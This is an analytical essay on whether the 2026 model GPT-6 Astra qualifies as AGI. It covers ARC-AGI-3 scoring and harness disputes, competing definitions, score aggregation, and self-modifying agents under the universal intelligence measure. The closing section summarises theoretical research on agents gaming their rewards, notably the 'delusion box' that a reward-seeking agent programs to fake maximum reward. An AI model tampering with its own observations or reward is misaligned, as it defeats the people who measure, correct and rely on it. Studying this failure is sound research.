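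To get the human figures, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a San Francisco testing center. It kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch results of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI.

That 100% means that somebody could finish every game, though most people can't. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the public games that add up to 145 complete wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. In the game bp35, only 2 of 14 people won. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. The benchmark compares AI with a fairly good player because the median for each level leaves out everyone who got stuck.

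The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at the start of September. Version 3 seems to measure something that version 2 did not, since Sol scored 92.5% on version 2 but only 7.8% on version 3. The gap persists in smaller models, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which in November scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games.

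Astra also beat the human baseline for efficiency. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, but it acknowledged that Astra had surpassed them by this measure.

Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" still depends on which resource you count. The foundation chose to use a single count of actions to represent data, time, computing power and risk. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while people cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The action count also leaves out what Astra learned in training, which Chollet's 2019 definition would include as prior knowledge or experience.

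### One model, two scores

Astra got 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another. The difference is mostly a matter of memory.

With the Standard harness, the model's private reasoning disappears after each move, so the model can carry forward only the notes in its visible reply. With the other harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, the private reasoning carries over from move to move, and the system summarizes the history when it gets too long to fit. The human testers kept their memories between moves, which is a reason to think the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people.

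The foundation adopted the second harness only after a dispute. It originally used no harness for official scores, arguing that a real AGI wouldn't need special help with a new task. It had good evidence that such help can make scores misleading. A harness from Duke University, whose designers had worked with a few of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

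In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly. The official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action and cut the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest moves instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products.

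Chollet responded, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are off limits. He considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer, although they create "a potential parity issue" when companies offer different ones. That distinction seems sensible. The foundation now publishes both scores.

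| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness even changes which model comes first. In the figures for the newer models, from Faisal and ARC Prize, Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra under the Standard rules but behind it with the Provider Adapter.

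ARC Prize tested Astra at six reasoning settings. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six, including the one with no extra reasoning. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Astra could evidently work out the games in either case, so the Standard score must depend heavily on how well it writes notes to itself. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to cope under those conditions, which is a defensible requirement but a different one from being able to learn an unfamiliar game.

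The models also improved a great deal. Sol scored 7.8% in July and Astra scored 62.7% in September under much the same minimal rules, and memory settings can't explain the difference.

The dispute weakens one earlier conclusion. In the spring, the foundation studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and traced their scores of under 1% to three kinds of reasoning error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The errors may well have been real. But OpenAI's experiment found that the harness caused much of the confusion even in a later model, so a score near zero was weaker evidence about the models than it appeared.

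### Two other tests

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 a little over one, and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months. Other hard tests have also been used up. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When the test launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared it saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

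The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, still leaves plenty of room for improvement. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent first scored 2.5%. About a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 but only about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum score on both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath.

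Chollet and colleagues had offered a possible explanation in January 2026, when they argued that reasoning models do reliably well where they already have the relevant knowledge and something can check their answers. Mathematics problems and grid puzzles fit that description, but freelance projects often don't, because someone has to judge whether the work is good.

### Did the goalposts move?

Some people were ready to call Astra AGI, but ARC Prize was not. The foundation pointed out that it had said at launch that saturating version 3 would not prove AGI, and that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. This might look like moving the goalposts, since the organizers say the test wasn't decisive after a model passes it, then start work on a harder one.

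ARC Prize replies that it designed the series to evolve along with AI, and the record mostly supports this. In December 2024, before anyone outside had seen version 2, it said that passing the benchmark didn't amount to AGI and that two more versions were on the way. Chollet also gave a criterion for stopping, saying that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize (2025) repeated this when it launched version 2, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls the remaining gap "definitionally a moving target". The foundation said what each old version had missed and put its plans on record early, so its revisions have two of the three marks of a justified revision.

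The 2024 criterion does less well on the third, naming a result that would satisfy it, because no score on any one test can. It is met only when the people who design the tests can't think of another one, and they decide how long to keep looking. The ARC Prize foundation has also sometimes used a simpler standard. Its page introducing the games said that we can declare AGI when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". Astra did match it, by the foundation's own measure. The foundation can fairly answer that its definition covers every skill a person can acquire and that 135 small games do not. Astra's 21% on freelance work supports that answer.

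The foundation was less careful about what failures meant. When it released its data on human players, ARC Prize wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The conclusion was probably right, but the data were weaker evidence for it than ARC Prize claimed, because part of the gap between those players and the models came from a harness that discarded the models' earlier reasoning. The foundation did change the scoring in the models' favor that spring by using the median human player as the baseline instead of the second-best, which raised scores by about half a percentage point.

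Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027, and that it will test invention through tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself and each version is better at producing the next.

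Every version so far has used tasks that people could solve with no special training, and the 2024 criterion makes sense only if that continues. A test of invention could still use such tasks, because ordinary people do invent things, such as a new game or a way to fix a broken shelf, but hardly anyone can improve an AI system. The foundation will be applying the same standard as before if about ten members of the public try each task in ARC-AGI-4 and at least two succeed. If only researchers can do the tasks, the foundation will be comparing models with experts instead of ordinary people, and a model could fail the new test while meeting the definition of AGI behind the first three.

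## Why definitions disagree about the same model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on this period as when AGI was created, and said, "I think it might be about this model." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived."

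Neither of them gave a test. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing, as Siegler noted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal, looked for a definition, test or threshold in the two statements and reported in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that it found none.

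Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, answered both men. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model pretty impressive and probably a genuine advance, but said that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI and that he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. At the end of 2024 he had made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

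The AGI Society took a more laborious approach and checked Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Astra had plenty of scores, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. But many of the proposed tests had never been tried on it. For Turing's imitation game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Other tests need a robot, such as Steve Wozniak's, which requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

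The society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only put it into a form that a computer could check.

### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This standard is demanding because the systems have to beat people, not just match them, and work largely alone, and the wording doesn't exclude physical work such as nursing or plumbing. "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages.

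Astra doesn't appear to meet the charter's definition. It scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, all of which a person can do on a computer. The plural "systems" is open to a different objection. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus pointed out that a company could replace every job one at a time, each with its own specialized program. That would satisfy the charter without any one program being general.

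Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. AI itself also changes the price of work. Suppose AI outperforms people at work worth $40 of every $100 that an economy spends on labor. If competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%, and people buy no more of it than before, it is worth $4 out of a new total of $64, or about 6%. The AI can do the same work as before, but the share of economically valuable work at which it outperforms people has fallen from 40% to 6%. Anyone using the charter's definition should therefore fix the prices at some date in advance. Otherwise the standard will become harder to meet as AI lowers prices, even though nobody decided to change it.

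Google DeepMind's researchers avoided a single threshold. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rate performance separately from breadth. A general system is one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It is "Emerging" if it equals or somewhat beats an unskilled person, and the higher levels compare it with adults who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Performance across most tasks |
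|---|---|
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues already rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI in 2023. They thought Competent AGI, which nobody had built, was closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

Astra is at least Emerging, but it is hard to say whether it is Competent. That level is defined by a percentile of skilled adults, and calculating a percentile requires a spread of human results on the same task, which hardly any of Astra's benchmarks have. ARC-AGI-3 compares Astra with people, but they were members of the public playing an unfamiliar game, not skilled adults. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks a system should be tested on and what share of them it must master.

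In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) tried to supply that list. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this across ten domains, drawing on a theory from psychometrics, the study of mental testing, that sorts human abilities into broad groups. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth ten points, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI.

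GPT-4 scored 27% by this method and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns. Nobody seems to have scored Astra in the same way. It would surely do better than GPT-5 on reasoning, given its results on unfamiliar games. It might still get zero for memory storage, because Forrester says it loses what it learns during a session when the run ends.

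The Marcus–Brundage tasks are more concrete. An AI would have to

- follow a new film, including its plot twists, and answer questions about it;
- do the same with a new novel;
- write short biographies without making things up;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description;
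- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The two men treated success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Astra has come closest to succeeding on the games and the proofs, but the ARC games are much smaller than commercial ones, and formalizing one proof, even a very hard one, doesn't show that Astra could formalize whichever proof it was given from the literature.

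To pass, a system can fail at most two tasks, so it has to succeed at one or more of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. Hardly any human would pass. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that several of the tasks sound more like superintelligence than AGI, which seems fair if failing is supposed to show that a system is not AGI. But, as with Turing's game, a pass can be good evidence even if a failure is not. It would be more informative to report the tasks separately, because an AI that can't follow a film lacks an ordinary human ability, while almost nobody can write an Oscar-winning screenplay.

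### The case that AGI came earlier

Some people think all of this sets the bar too high. Seven months before Astra came out, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four researchers at the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence. Their essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, starts from what we expect of people. Nobody is good at everything, and everyone makes silly mistakes, but we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence. By the same standard, they argued, a machine doesn't need to be perfect, know every field or think the way we do. It needs enough competence across enough areas, and we should judge that by its behavior, as we do with other people.

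Marcus replied in *Nature* with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. In his introduction to a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus accuses people who claim AGI has arrived of confusing high scores on benchmarks, which can often be gamed, with flexibility in the real world.

The disagreement is partly about whether benchmark scores carry over to unfamiliar work. If they do, Chen and colleagues have a strong case, and otherwise Marcus does. Astra's 21% on freelance projects favors Marcus. However, those projects include architecture, animation and game development, and the index compares Astra's work on each one with that of a professional in the trade. An ordinary adult who had to do all of them would probably score well below 21%. So 21% is poor for a replacement workforce but quite possibly superhuman when compared with one person.

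Forrester also says yes, placing Astra at the first of its four stages, "competent AGI". It defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester deserves some credit for publishing its criteria a year early, in August 2025. But it expects a system at the first stage to work only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which seems too narrow to call general.

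The verdicts look like this:

| Definition | Nearest evidence | Is Astra AGI? | Never tested on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | about 21% of freelance projects | No, on this evidence | most occupations, and all physical work |
| DeepMind's levels: Emerging | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 | Yes | – |
| DeepMind's levels: Competent | strong scores, few human percentiles | Unknown | a broad set of tasks against skilled adults |
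| Hendrycks and colleagues | GPT-5 at 57% | Unknown, probably no | the ten-domain assessment |
| Marcus and Brundage | Marcus knew of no success by any AI | Not shown | the ten tasks as a set |
| Chen and colleagues | models older than Astra | Yes | – |
| Forrester, first stage | ARC-AGI-3 and ordinary use | Yes | collaboration over months |

Three of the seven rows are a yes, but that count doesn't settle the question because the definitions measure different things. The last column is more useful for settling it, since running tests that already exist could narrow several of the disputes considerably.

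### How to add up an uneven profile

Even people who agree on the tasks and the scores can reach opposite verdicts, because they have to combine the scores somehow. Take an AI that scores 100 in nine of the ten domains and 0 in the other. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean adds the scores and divides by ten:

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root:

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

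Under one method the system is nearly AGI, and under the other it scores zero. People also use other rules, usually without stating them. The system easily qualifies if you require eight passes out of ten, as Marcus and Brundage do, but it fails if you look only at its lowest score. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, seems to have something like the lowest-score rule in mind. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do.

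The choice of average should depend on whether one ability can make up for the lack of another. The arithmetic mean assumes that it can. That is reasonable for estimating roughly how much of a set of unrelated tasks a system could handle, but not if most jobs need every ability at once. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, but they warn that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. It might prepare a self-contained tax return perfectly but fail as an accountant who has to remember what a client said last year.

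The geometric mean is flawed too, because it is very sensitive to scores near zero. If nine scores are 100 and the tenth is 1 instead of 0, the geometric mean jumps from 0 to 63. If the tenth is 10, the mean is 79. Finding a faint trace of memory would therefore change the result far more than finding a large improvement in another domain. GPT-5 scores 0 on memory storage, so its geometric mean over the ten domains is 0, the same as GPT-4's and that of any other system with a zero in at least one domain.

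The harness makes the disagreement worse. A model given a file for notes can remember things in a sense. Hendrycks and colleagues call tricks like this "capability contortions" and don't want to count them as real memory. Someone else might reasonably count the notes, because people such as accountants also rely on them at work. If the notes count, the memory score is no longer zero and the geometric mean rises sharply. Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because of a similar dispute.

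It's probably best to publish all ten scores and say in advance which rule will decide whether a model counts as AGI. A single percentage is convenient, but here it mostly reflects the choice of rule.

### Jaggedness

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in an essay on retiring the term AGI that the differences between definitions matter more because AI's abilities are jagged, meaning far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. As a result, a machine may meet one definition years before it meets the next. People once pictured AI improving smoothly, from mouse to chimp to human, or from preschooler to PhD. Had it done so, a machine would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time, and the differences between them would have interested mainly pedants.

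Suppose a system's scores rise by 20 points a year, and one definition of AGI requires a score of 80 in mathematics while another requires 80 in freelance work. If the system is equally good at both, it meets both definitions on the same day, but if its freelance score is 60 points lower, it meets the second definition three years after the first.

Astra is far better at hard mathematics and unfamiliar games than at freelance work. The definitions by which it is not AGI tend to give weight to its weak areas, as Toner's argument predicts.

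Jaggedness can't explain why people had different definitions in the first place, or why they hold on to them. Marcus and Chen's group both know of the same strengths and weaknesses and still disagree. Human abilities are jagged too. A professor of mathematics may be unable to cook or drive, but nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that she has general intelligence.

### A cloud seen from close up

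Toner also describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. If you point at a cloud from far away, everyone knows roughly where you mean. When the best AI could sort spam or read postcodes, "AGI" worked well enough as a name for something much more capable. Now the best systems are inside the cloud, and the term no longer tells anyone very much.

If that is right, we should see a lot of hedging, because people are judging borderline cases. Brockman did hedge when he talked about a gray, fuzzy thing, and so did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, when he said on a podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. We should also see serious people giving very different dates. Toner lists claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away.

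The image also implies that the argument will die down once AI comes out on the other side of the cloud. That will probably happen for the definitions based on work or test scores. But some of the disagreement is about which qualities count, rather than about borderline cases. A heap of sand is vague in one respect, the number of grains, and everybody agrees that adding sand makes it more of a heap. People who require consciousness of an AGI, by contrast, don't think that a higher score on freelance projects brings Astra any closer.

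### Essentially contested concepts

The argument over how to define AGI may never end. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) described a class of words, including "art" and "democracy", that people argue over endlessly and reasonably. Roughly, such a word names a valued achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently, and the standard for it can change with circumstances. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. All sides also look back to an original example, and their competition may help to develop what was good about it.

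AGI meets many of these conditions. People treat building it as an achievement, intelligence has many parts, and everyone takes the human mind as the original example. Gallie's account predicts that more data won't settle the dispute, because the two sides will weigh the data differently. It also explains why arguing over a definition can be worthwhile. Johnson understands what the charter means, but she thinks its definition rests on the wrong values, so she asks why economic value should set the threshold for intelligence at all.

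The fit is worst where people could simply use different words. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) checking whether an argument is merely about a word by banning the word and seeing what disagreement remains. If you ban "democracy", people still disagree about who should govern and how. Banning "AGI" leaves much less to dispute. Brockman and Marcus can agree that Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3 and did not win an Oscar. They would still disagree about whether Astra is robust enough for open-ended work, but they could settle that by testing.

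Gallie's label can also become an excuse. If every standard is forever open to dispute, nobody who announces AGI needs to offer one.

### Who benefits

Some critics think the conceptual questions are a distraction. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI vary mainly in ways that suit the finances of those who claim to be building it, or the "cultural mystique" of fringe ideologies. They think the vague promise of abundance also helps technology executives avoid accountability for the investment and public money they take.

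Huang is the best example of this view. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI that February and sold it the chips that trained Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, had just called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang announced AGI in his reply, which also mentioned the next 400,000 chips. It was his second such announcement that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

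Interests alone don't explain the disagreement, because the people with the most to gain don't always make the strongest claims. OpenAI had a lot to gain. It was preparing a stock market listing, and Walsh thinks it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Yet its official account left the term out of the launch, Brockman hedged, and Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns. OpenAI's incentives were also complicated by an agreement with Microsoft that for years gave a declaration of AGI legal consequences. Huang's announcement had little effect on investors, and *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) set out to explain why.

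Chen and colleagues made nearly the same claim as Huang, though unlike him they weren't selling chips. Sceptics have something at stake too. Marcus, for example, has a public reputation for doubting these systems and a bet on the ten tasks. Knowing people's interests helps us predict who will announce AGI loudly and without a test, and gives us a good reason to ask them for one. But we can't infer from those interests whether Astra is AGI, because a claim can be true even if it benefits the person making it.

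### Was the meaning ever clear?

Marcus has a simpler explanation. He says AGI had a reasonably clear meaning and people have been weakening it. In May 2023 he proposed that AGI should mean a flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as ours. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who had popularized the term, both approved. Marcus says he has kept this definition, while companies have replaced it with economic standards or profit targets, claimed to have reached AGI by redefining it, or written whole essays about AGI without defining it.

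He is right that some definitions, such as Forrester's first stage, have become very easy to meet. But he gets the chronology wrong. He treats OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", from February 2023, as the original standard and the charter's economic wording as a later retreat, although the charter is five years older. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about whether machines could do work that would otherwise need human intelligence, so the economic reading of AGI is as old as the term.

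Goertzel and Legg's approval also left the meaning unsettled. Six months later, Legg co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, which placed ChatGPT at the lowest level of AGI, while Marcus thought current models were far from AGI. Two people can endorse the same definition and disagree about which machines meet it, because a comparison with human intelligence doesn't specify which tasks to compare, which people to compare against or how reliable the machine must be.

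Marcus's tasks have changed too, although his definition hasn't. A bet he offered Elon Musk in the early 2020s included working as a competent cook in any kitchen. The 2024 list has no cooking, which makes it easier for a machine without a body, but it includes the Oscar and the Nobel Prize, which make it harder in other ways.

Some people complain that the standard for AGI is being lowered, and others complain that it is being raised. Forrester accuses independent critics of moving AGI toward superintelligence, and says that Marcus helped write the ten-domain definition and then shifted the debate to his ten tasks. That chronology is wrong, because the tasks came ten months before the definition. It seems that both easy and hard definitions have existed since the beginning, and that each side remembers the ones it prefers as the original.

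Jaggedness and the unstated rules for adding up scores seem to best explain why careful people disagree about Astra in particular. Interests explain the tone of the announcements better than they explain the substance of the dispute. Gallie's idea is most useful for disagreements that no amount of testing would settle, such as whether care work should count for as much as coding.

### Should we drop the term?

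Toner thinks it's time to move on from the term "AGI". In her view it stopped being useful as early as 2022, because the first ChatGPT was clearly more general than any earlier AI but not human-level in most respects. She thinks the term is now harmful when one person in a conversation uses it to mean an existing chatbot with tools, another uses it to mean an AI that could run civilization without us, and a third uses it to mean a conscious machine that works like a brain.

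She suggests replacing the term with whatever you actually mean. If you expect the world to change abruptly at some point, she suggests naming the milestone and explaining why it matters. It might be AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips, or AI with moral status. If you only mean that much more progress is coming, you can say that, or use "superintelligence", which is still far enough away to be useful as a direction. She also likes vivid milestones, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year, because people are unlikely to interpret them differently.

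Marcus would presumably object that this excuses companies. He has complained about people who try to "revoke" the goalposts as well as those who move them, and a firm that raised money by promising AGI might be glad to hear that the term no longer means anything. Altman called the term irrelevant shortly before his colleague announced the AGI era. Forrester's more practical objection is that the label changes behavior. A company that writes "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model" might make different plans. That is true, but the plans will be better only if the label is accurate.

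A reader who commented on Toner's essay doubted that "superintelligence" would hold up any better, since misleading definitions of it are already appearing. This seems likely, because the term is also vague, as Toner admits, and will run into the same trouble as "AGI" when AI gets close enough. Her specific milestones are more promising, but some are more precise than others. "As adaptable as humans" doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with how much help, and those questions made "AGI" hard to define. Self-sufficient AI is much easier to check, because we can observe whether people still have to keep the power stations running.

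## What a test assumes about the system it measures

Anyone who says that GPT-6 Astra is or isn't AGI assumes that the system people tested is the one they will go on using. Driving tests rely on the same assumption. An examiner watches someone drive for half an hour and licenses them for years, because people's driving usually changes slowly. A system that redesigns itself could be very different the day after its test.

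Suppose system A scores 80% on a benchmark and stays there. System B scores 60% on day 0, but it rewrites its own code every night and gains 5 points a day. B draws level with A on day 4 and reaches 100% on day 8 if it keeps improving at that rate. Which system is better therefore depends on when it will be used. Someone with tax returns to file on day 0 should use A. Someone who needs a system for the next month should probably choose B, although its total output won't catch up with A's until day 8.

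The score also needs a resource budget, because B's nightly rewriting takes computing power. If the testers give B no computing power for redesign, it stays at 60%. If they give it half the usual amount and it gains 2.5 points a day, it catches up with A on day 8 instead of day 4. A might also use extra computing power, for example to make several attempts at each question, in which case 80% understates what A could do on B's budget.

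Extending a line through B's first few scores would be risky, because its gains may shrink. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, describes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) how a program that makes other programs run faster might improve itself by 20% when first applied to its own code, by 3% the second time, and soon by nothing. If B gains 5 points on the first night and half as much each night after, its gains add up to 10 points and its score never passes 70%. Its score on day 1 would be 65% whether or not its later gains shrank.

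### A definition with room for change

The best-known formal definition of intelligence works surprisingly well for a system like B. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), researchers are about as close to consensus on this definition as on any universal one.

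Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the sentence into a formula. An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. Its environment could be a chess game, a maze or a tax return, and it sends the agent observations along with a reward, a number that reflects how well the agent is doing. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E

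- π is the agent, described as a rule. It takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

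Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they wanted to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but we would think it an odd choice.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, since chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

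The formula doesn't require π to keep the same code. In one environment from Legg and Hutter's paper, the agent can choose "up" or "down" and gets a reward only when it switches. Suppose an agent starts with a program that always chooses "up", earns nothing for ten turns, and then replaces that program with one that alternates. Although the agent has run two programs, its behavior follows one rule: choose "up" until ten turns have gone unrewarded, then alternate. That whole rule is π, so the agent gets a single score.

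The same is true of B in principle. Its scores of 60% today and 80% on day 4 both belong to one long policy. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) formalizes this. At each step, its self-modifying agent outputs an action and the program that will choose the next action, within fixed limits on computing time and memory. The score goes to the first program, which gets credit for choosing good successors.

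Legg and Hutter also faced a problem much like the choice between A and B. They compared an agent that earns 0.9 every turn with one that averages 0.2 per turn for 80 turns while it explores, then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at turn 640 and leads from then on. Discounting future rewards at a fixed rate would decide which agent ranks higher, but every rate implies a horizon, and some task will always need a longer one. A horizon of five moves, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

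Their solution was to cap the total reward, so its timing can differ between environments. In the up-and-down example, the reward halves every turn, so an agent that takes ten turns to rewrite itself misses more than 99% of it. In an environment where the reward comes later, the same delay would lose the agent almost none of it.

So the definition still applies to agents that redesign themselves, but a short test captures even less of what it defines. Suppose two agents behave identically for a thousand turns, after which one rewrites itself and the other doesn't. Their universal intelligence could be very different, yet no thousand-turn test could distinguish them. The formula was already impractical, because no program can calculate K exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the formula "only a theoretical definition" that is unsuitable for evaluating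 real agents directly. AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest, is also impractical because, as Orseau and Ring note, it would compute forever and never act.

### When the world can edit the agent

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and environment only exchange signals, so the environment can't look inside the agent or alter it. Real programs are stored on disks in data centers, where an engineer, a virus or the program itself can change them. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied what happens as the environment gains more access to the agent. At some point, the agent can no longer be described as a separate policy.

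*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) begins with an environment that can read the agent's code but not change it. Even then, the agent's behavior alone no longer determines its reward. Suppose another program will trade with the agent only after reading its code and checking that the agent will keep its side of the bargain. Two agents that would always act identically might then get different offers, because one has code that is easier to check.

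The same paper introduced the Simpleton Gambit, in which an agent is offered an enormous reward for changing itself so that it can only ever take one default action. A reward-maximizing agent should accept if the offer is genuine, as LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, but it does very badly if it has misjudged the offer. An agent that accepted a genuine offer would have a high total reward, but anyone who tested it afterward would find that it could only take the default action.

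In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that an agent can program to replace what it observes. An agent that seeks reward will set the box to report the maximum reward. They calculated that it will do this, at the latest, once its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1 / (2 − *r*), where *r* is the average reward it expects without the box. If *r* is 0.5, for example, that threshold is two-thirds. Of the four kinds of agent they considered, only the one that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, because fake observations teach it nothing about the world.

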